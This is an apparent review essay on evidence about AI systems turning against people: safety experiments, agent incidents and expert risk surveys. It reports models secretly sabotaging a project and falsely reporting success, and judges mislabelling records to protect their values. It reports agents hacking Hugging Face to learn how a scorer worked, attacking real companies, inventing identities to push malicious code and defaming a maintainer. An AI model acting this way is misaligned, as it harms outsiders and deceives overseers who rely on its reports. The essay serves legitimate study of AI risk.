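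Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. So it altered the job to keep running without having any effect, reported success, and admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. This resembles instrumental reasoning much more closely than the blackmail did, because the model predicted how people would respond and chose a method to avoid that response.

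Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 sabotaged the work secretly, and only once. Open interference was more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 changed or held up the project without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model is safe, because one that secretly sabotaged the project 10% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of not doing so in any of them. The researchers also refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, until they found something worrying. Their results show that the behaviour exists, but they can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often it happens in real use.

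Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made little visible difference. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it suspected a test. In the DeepMind shutdown test, suspicion may have made compliance less likely. In 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. The share was 89% when the team had warned it in advance.

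Researchers therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion by adjusting a result up or down by a fixed amount. They also can't always tell when a model is suspicious. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but they accept that it could have recognised one without mentioning it.

The perfect scores on the blackmail test are also less reliable for later models, which could have read about the scenario during training. The models Kutasov and colleagues used couldn't have, because their original training finished before Anthropic published it. Anthropic's changes to training did improve behaviour in unrelated tests, which is good evidence of a real change, but the blackmail test is now a poor measure of its size.

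### How models rank human lives

If an AI's survival and a person's came into conflict, the outcome could depend on how much the AI valued each. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such values by giving 23 models thousands of choices between two outcomes, which the models had to answer with "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property.

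The researchers then looked for a single ranking that would reproduce the answers. They gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the model picks each half the time. If x is better by one unit of the combined spread in the denominator, the model picks it 84% of the time. Rankings of this kind fitted larger models better. The largest models also contradicted themselves in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

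To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve of the form a × ln N + b for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is fixed at e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. A similar calculation put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one nationality to another if asked directly.

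These numbers are weaker evidence of how a model would act than they seem. On a logarithmic curve, saving ten people instead of one counts as much as saving ten million instead of one million. It is hard to believe any AI would act on that consistently. The question about wellbeing is also different from asking whether the model would let a person die to stay switched on.

More reassuringly, larger models tended to rank outcomes lower if AIs gained power by force. But they also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own values had changed a great deal, which would be worrying in an AI that people needed to correct. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

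Later work questions whether models' answers come from a single ranking. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If it had a single ranking and its inconsistency were just random noise of the same kind in every comparison, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds violations of this rule even when the wording and order of the options stay the same, and proposes that models draw on several rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, reached a similar conclusion about the prices that models think a person would pay for things. Their result is less direct evidence about models' own preferences, because the models were estimating someone else's.

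An even more serious doubt is whether the rankings affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the ranking method on seven newer models, and it predicted 94% of the answers they had held back. They then asked each model to write a piece, such as an essay or a translation, for an imaginary competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the prize.

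| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| A plea for extra effort, against no plea | 77% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 41% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. The other rows show that they could have done better, and that the judges could tell the difference. Models wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful (bottom row), so a prize could change their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A value deliberately trained into a model may therefore affect its behaviour while a preference that shows up only in forced choices does not.

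So the rankings have persisted in newer models, but the evidence that they act as goals has weakened. They are relevant to the argument about indifference because, even on the most alarming reading, GPT-4o placed a positive, if unequal, value on human lives, which an indifferent AI would not. Christiano thought that even a very small preference of that kind might save humanity, but it would have to guide the AI's actions as well as its answers.

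### Bad code and talk of enslaving people

In the remaining experiment, no one stood in the model's way. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published paper, reports that the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

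Models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The request apparently mattered because it changed what the code implied about the AI writing it. An AI that secretly gives people dangerous code is acting maliciously, and the model seems to have learned to act that way in general.

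Mew collected reactions to this finding in *EXPERT REACTION*. The computer scientist Andrew Lensen said he wouldn't have expected training on bad code to lead an advanced model to suggest murder. His colleague Simon McCallum said that, luckily, this was mostly not happening to public models.

The 20% figure makes the effect look more common than it was. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley's team picked those eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. (This is the neuroscientist Ariel Goldstein, not the philosopher who wrote about war with AI.)

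Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, which they designed not to invite a bad answer. In one, the speaker had been betrayed by someone they trusted. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but only two of the 12 openly available models, both very large, did so in both of their training runs.

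The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill they were teaching. The effect is therefore fairly easy to prevent if the developer knows to look for it.

Training a model on better stories about AI doesn't seem to prevent later narrow training from making it misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose original training text treated AI differently, including one with extra examples of well-behaved AIs. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A developer that used stories to stop blackmail could lose some of the benefit if a customer later trained the model on careless data.

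*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied widely between questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw bad answers afterwards. This suggests that the training brings out tendencies the model already had, which fits imitation well. Instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation, because the models had nothing to gain by praising slavery in answer to a philosophical question.

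The experiment supports the claim that training can have broad effects that nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence that training produces a lasting goal. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that models like these contradict themselves when researchers ask the same thing repeatedly. The models also sound hostile, whereas the usual argument about superintelligence involves an indifferent AI.

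### Changing only the consequences

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues separates the explanations better because it changes only one sentence. Each model read records of another AI refusing an operator's instructions, some for work on mass surveillance and others for experiments meant to cause distress in AI models. The model then had to label whether the other AI had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

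In one version, the prompt said that developers would use records with that label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would instead use records with the opposite label, so that an honest answer would protect the refusals, the model gave the wrong label 17% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%.

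The two versions had the same records, role and question and differed only in the effect of the answer, but the models answered them differently. In their written reasoning, the models often gave the same explanation, that an honest label would train away behaviour they considered right. They may have acquired those values through imitation, but their choice of label looks like means-end reasoning.

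Contrived instructions account for some of the effect. When the researchers used a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 7%, mostly because the model began refusing to answer, which Anthropic's rules allow. But several Claude models still sometimes gave false answers even when explicitly allowed to decline, at rates from 4% for Mythos Preview to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original version, between 1% and 14%. The records all involved values that Claude models hold strongly, so other models might behave similarly when their own values are at stake.

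This is relevant to keeping one's present final goals, one of the five instrumental goals in Bostrom's list. Nobody had threatened the judging models or told them to protect anything. The values they protected were mostly humane, and many people would also refuse to help with mass surveillance. But developers already use AI judges to help train new models, and a judge that had learned a harmful value would have the same reason to give false labels. Its developers would then find that value harder to detect and remove.

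## Incidents: what AI agents have done to people and organisations

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies' systems, used false identities with software developers and published a written attack on a volunteer. The people affected were real, unlike the executive in the blackmail experiment. But most of the agents were taking tests, and some may have thought everyone they dealt with was part of the test.

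An agent that harms someone may see that person as a threat, an obstacle, or irrelevant to what it is doing. Only the first case would directly support the claim that a superintelligence would judge people dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

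Fortune (2026) reported the first explanation, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. It also reported that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The fullest account of the motive is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

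The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer actually made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags.

METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and sort the reasons those attackers gave. Most attackers gave several reasons.

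| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records, although METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. None of the listed motives concerned the people at Hugging Face.

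Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another kept using its stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for a dataset, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. So the agents weren't completely indifferent to people, but METR found that such scruples very rarely changed what they did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

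The agents were much more considerate of each other. Some gave up their chance of passing and ended their own runs in experiments that might help the others. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." This doesn't fit well with a general wish to survive, but the threat of being switched off would hardly deter an agent that will end its own run to help others. Training may explain the helpfulness. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and METR did not investigate further.

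OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company paused some tests, replaced the system and let experiments restart on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in May, and that OpenAI judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

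The agents obtained private database records and code from Hugging Face and shared them on the message board. Early on 12 July, most of the attackers stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the others the next day.

METR's counts are approximate. The AI agents that sorted the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. Around 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI also chose the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise. The general finding is more reliable than the counts, because the agents' messages to each other were also mostly about tricking the scorer until the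 attack became the main topic.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description is fair, because the agents prioritised a passing score over doing the exercise. But this is still very different from having a goal that involves humanity.

### Claude's attacks on real targets

Claude models attacked real organisations in four other incidents, which Anthropic later examined in detail. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

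Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then copied the company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

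Anthropic at first said the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated, but withdrew that explanation after testing it. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

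The company now concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless about the consequences. The company found no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

This is close to what the argument about indifference predicts, on a small scale. Mythos 5 gave the victims' interests little weight compared with a flag in a game. But it did stop once it could no longer misread the situation, which a completely indifferent agent would have had no reason to do.

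### False identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the most direct case of an agent acting against people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

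In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, the agent seems to have wrongly connected the project with its task. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, and the agent invented several identities to press for it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. The maintainer refused to approve it.

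AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI had itself made the behaviour possible by deliberately allowing internet access, turning off the developers' safety filters and giving no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had all they needed.

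AISI explains the agent's behaviour as an attempt to finish the exercise. The maintainer was an obstacle, but the agent needed their approval, so it had a reason to manipulate them and none to get rid of them. Nobody is sure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently took the developers for part of the scenario.

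### The volunteer who refused an agent's code

In February 2026, outside any test, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. The agent responded with a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) interprets the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

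If he is right, the agent treated him much as Mythos 5 treated the British test's maintainer, as someone whose approval it needed and might be able to force. It is also plausible that the agent was imitating the many angry posts programmers have written online after someone rejected their work. A model trained on those posts could write another without expecting it to change anything. The post doesn't show which explanation is right, but neither requires the agent to have any opinion of people in general.

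Early accounts did not include the person running the agent. Willison (2026) thought the agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and was autonomous enough to publish the post in response to the rejection. An anonymous operator later came forward and said they had supervised it very little, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later post by Shambaugh. 404 Media still called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent. The known harm was to one man's reputation, and the agent had no power to do more to him.

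### Hostile posts on Moltbook

The most openly hostile statements came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. An agent named "evil" posted a manifesto demanding the "total deletion" of human influence, which drew nearly 3,000 comments. Other agents announced that humanity was obsolete. No one had told them to attack people, so at first glance this is the best evidence that AIs left to themselves turn against humans.

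Posts hostile to humans were rare. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts for key words and found 646 against humans and 13,644 in favour, a ratio of one to 21. Many of the hostile posts were satire. Key words are a crude measure of attitude, but the imbalance is so large that many posts could be misclassified without reversing it.

There is also good evidence that people were behind much of it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of MIRI traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

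Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by their owners. Agents on the forum normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so their posts should be evenly spaced unless a person intervenes. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggests an agent acting on its own, and one above 1 suggests a person intervening. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li also traced six viral themes, including the hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

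Li used the forum's 44-hour shutdown to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so accounts with attentive owners should have come back first, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. The method is still uncertain for any single account. An agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and a person who tells an agent to post may not tell it what to write.

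Regular posting doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that give an agent its beliefs, manner and topics. An agent whose owner had set it up as an enemy of humanity could post threats on schedule for weeks with no further help. The manifesto is therefore poor evidence of what the underlying model would say without such a role. Nobody has connected the manifesto to an attack on anyone.

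### How the incidents fit the four reasons

None of these agents tried to stop people from permanently shutting it down or building a rival AI. Concealment was the closest any of them came to treating humans as a threat. The agent in the British test hid what it had done after the warning, and one of the Hugging Face attackers considered keeping a method quiet, partly because someone might fix the flaw. Both were protecting their chance of finishing their task. METR found that the attackers often planned to get round automated checks but rarely thought about hiding from people.

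The resource argument fits these incidents better. Agents took people's login details, computers and data, and two-thirds of the attackers in METR's sample sought equipment or access for general use. This is a mild form of instrumental convergence, since agents given many different exercises sought the same things. However, they had no use for people's bodies or land.

No agent in these incidents treated people as unnecessary. The two that pressured maintainers did so because they needed the maintainers to accept their code. An agent that could approve its own code would have had no reason to deceive anyone, but it would also have had less reason to care what the maintainers thought.

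Most of the damage was a side effect. One company lost records to Opus 4.7 because of its name, and the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had nothing to do with its exercise. In each case, the agent's conduct is better explained by its pursuit of a task than by any view of humans. This doesn't refute the argument about superintelligence, which doesn't require hostility. But the argument does require a lasting goal that people permanently obstruct, and an agent trying to win an exercise may give up when the exercise ends.

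### Missing totals and uncertain motives

The known incidents are those that someone noticed, investigated and chose to publish. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and has called for companies to track such cases systematically. A collection like this can't include cases in which an agent successfully hid what it did. It also leans towards hacking tests, where developers remove safeguards and tell the agent to attack something. Databases that accept public reports, by contrast, include cases nobody has confirmed. In the AI Incident Database, for example, MJ Rathbun is described as having "allegedly" published its post.

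A count of incidents also needs a total to compare it with, and the choice of total can change the rate enormously. In the British test, Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only its four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to attack someone in ordinary work, because the first comes from a test with open internet access and no filters, and the second includes a vast number of runs in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent could have gained by harming an outsider, and nobody has published that number. Anthropic's search also relied on software to find the right records, and an earlier search of 141,000 had missed one of the four incidents.

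Motives are harder still to establish. Investigators mostly read what an agent wrote while it worked, and Anthropic's first account of Claude's attacks was wrong because the company took that writing at face value. One of its experimental monitoring systems made the same mistake when researchers tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, accepting the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place. Rerunning an incident with one fact changed is a better test, as it was for Mythos 5, but it requires access to the model. METR had no access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away.

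## Expert judgement: which reasons specialists find convincing

Specialists who have seen the same evidence disagree widely about whether AI will kill everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of catastrophe from under 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These estimates don't show which reasons convinced the people who gave them, or what they expect an AI to do.

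### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) looked for the reasons in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two AI models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared their work and wrote the final version. Episodes from 2018 to March 2026 yielded 209 conclusions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

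The main pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers in 14 chains of argument, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. In another 11 chains, speakers argued that technology would outpace human oversight. Among the optimists, 10 speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. In six chains, optimists argued that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people, because people, not evolution, design it.

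Only about one in eight pessimistic conclusions therefore relied on the idea that an AI's goals would leave no place for humans. That idea is close to the argument about indifference, but it leaves open whether the AI would remove people as threats, take their resources or kill them by accident.

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that conflicted. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if the two speakers resolved a more basic one.

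| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Present and past facts | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

Speakers disagreed mostly about whether AI is a designed object whose makers can foresee and control its behaviour, or something whose abilities and failures will surprise them. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. This disagreement comes before the question of what an AI in charge would do with people. Speakers rarely disagreed about whether extinction would be bad.

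Podcast guests aren't a random sample of specialists, and the arguments they make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against AI-written summaries, so they wouldn't have caught errors there. Still, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts, and few of them moved much closer to agreement.

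### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. It asked specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate various risks by 2100 and to try to change each other's minds. Few people changed their minds. The median answers about AI were:

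| By 2100, AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

A common objection to higher extinction figures was that killing everyone would be very hard because some people would survive in remote places. RAND's later study also found that extinction would be very hard to bring about. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so an AI would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

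The objection helps explain why both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed. The superforecasters' figure for extinction was 18% of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the groups had fairly similar views about how often a catastrophe would kill everyone, and differed mainly about whether AI would cause one.

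Nobody can score these forecasts properly, because extinction would leave no one to do it. If people are still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% probability and the experts 97%, a difference too small to show who judged the danger better.

On one of the tournament's short-term questions, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to put less trust in forecasts of safety that assume AI will stay weak. But people who are good at predicting what AI can do may not be good at predicting whether it would kill people.

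### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Grace, who wrote about trading with ants, has led a much larger survey four times, according to her *FAQ* for the research group AI Impacts. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In one question, it asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

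The median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave an answer of at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but opinion may have shifted much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that nearly half of researchers in the 2022 survey already gave a chance of 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome. The average also rose only modestly, from 16.2% in 2023.

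The question is much broader than the claim that a superintelligence would judge people dangerous or unnecessary. It also covers permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying, and disasters in which people use AI against each other, for example to design a virus. Around 70% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The most common concern was false information, at 83%.

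Wording affects the answers too. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because the broad question includes every case covered by the narrow one. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

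Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argues that the survey's framing of its question inflates the danger. AI Impacts points out that a more general question about "extremely bad" outcomes also had a median of 5%. But that question gave human extinction as its example, so its result doesn't fully answer the objection. In a different study, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their own main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results don't conflict, because someone can believe that extinction has a 10% chance and that another problem deserves more attention now.

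### Who answers, and about what

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023 to take its survey. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That needn't make the estimates of danger too low, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also fear it more.

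Survey results can depend very heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to almost the same question from people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, but the audience's prior interest probably explains much of the difference.

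Estimates from well-known individuals are harder still to compare, because each person chooses which outcome, period and conditions to talk about.

| Person | Chance of human extinction | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
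| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Hinton's from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Irving's and Williams's figures come from *Will AI kill us all* (2026), which cites a press report for Williams's. If the risk is the same each year, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, while 70% in three years is about 33% a year. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

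Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews that Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's warning that the interviews aren't representative. Palisade found interviewees through its contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders take extinction seriously, but they don't show how many do.

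### What would happen after a takeover

A forecast of extinction by misaligned AI combines a guess about how likely a takeover is with a guess about what the AI would then do to people. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, which implies about a 50% chance of most people dying if a takeover happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, but that is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in any way soon after building powerful AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon, which is a statement about control rather than deaths.

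Estimates that assume a takeover come closer to testing the reasons an AI might have for killing people.

| Source of the estimate | If misaligned AIs take over |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, first version | 50% that over 99% of people die, 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, revised version | 40% that over half of people die, 20% that over 99% do |
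| Greenblatt, longer notes | Half of all people die on average, and a 25% chance of extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain that everyone dies |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, first posted his extinction estimate as a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* and later lowered it in the same comment. He also wrote Redwood Research's published notes on deaths after a takeover. He has revised the estimate both up and down, and he calls the numbers in the comment "very rough".

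Christiano and Soares disagree about why an AI would kill people. Christiano thinks the most likely cause is conflict between AIs. He also thinks weak AIs killing people to win control, or AIs with unusual preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of humans, are more likely causes than complete indifference, where an AI kills people for the resources they use. One reason he ranks indifference lower is that he estimates an AI would gain very little by killing everyone.

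Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That largely rules out what Christiano considers the main cause of death. But Soares thinks an AI is very unlikely to care about people in a way that would keep them alive, so he expects that even a peaceful victory by a single AI would kill everyone.

The risk estimate in Greenblatt's notes depends heavily on this last assumption. He puts the chance that AIs would have some motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people despite such a motive at about 15%. Together these give a 28% chance of mass death from industrial expansion, which he lowers to about 25% because AIs might not want to expand quickly. If the chance of a motive were only 10–15%, as one reader of the notes thought, the 28% would become nearly 90%. Greenblatt's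 estimate is therefore well below near-certainty mostly because of his guess that AIs would value keeping people alive, or that others might reward them for it.

Different definitions of death explain less of the gap than they seem to. Soares counts replacement by a preferred version as death, and Greenblatt similarly counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent or scans their minds into computers against their will.

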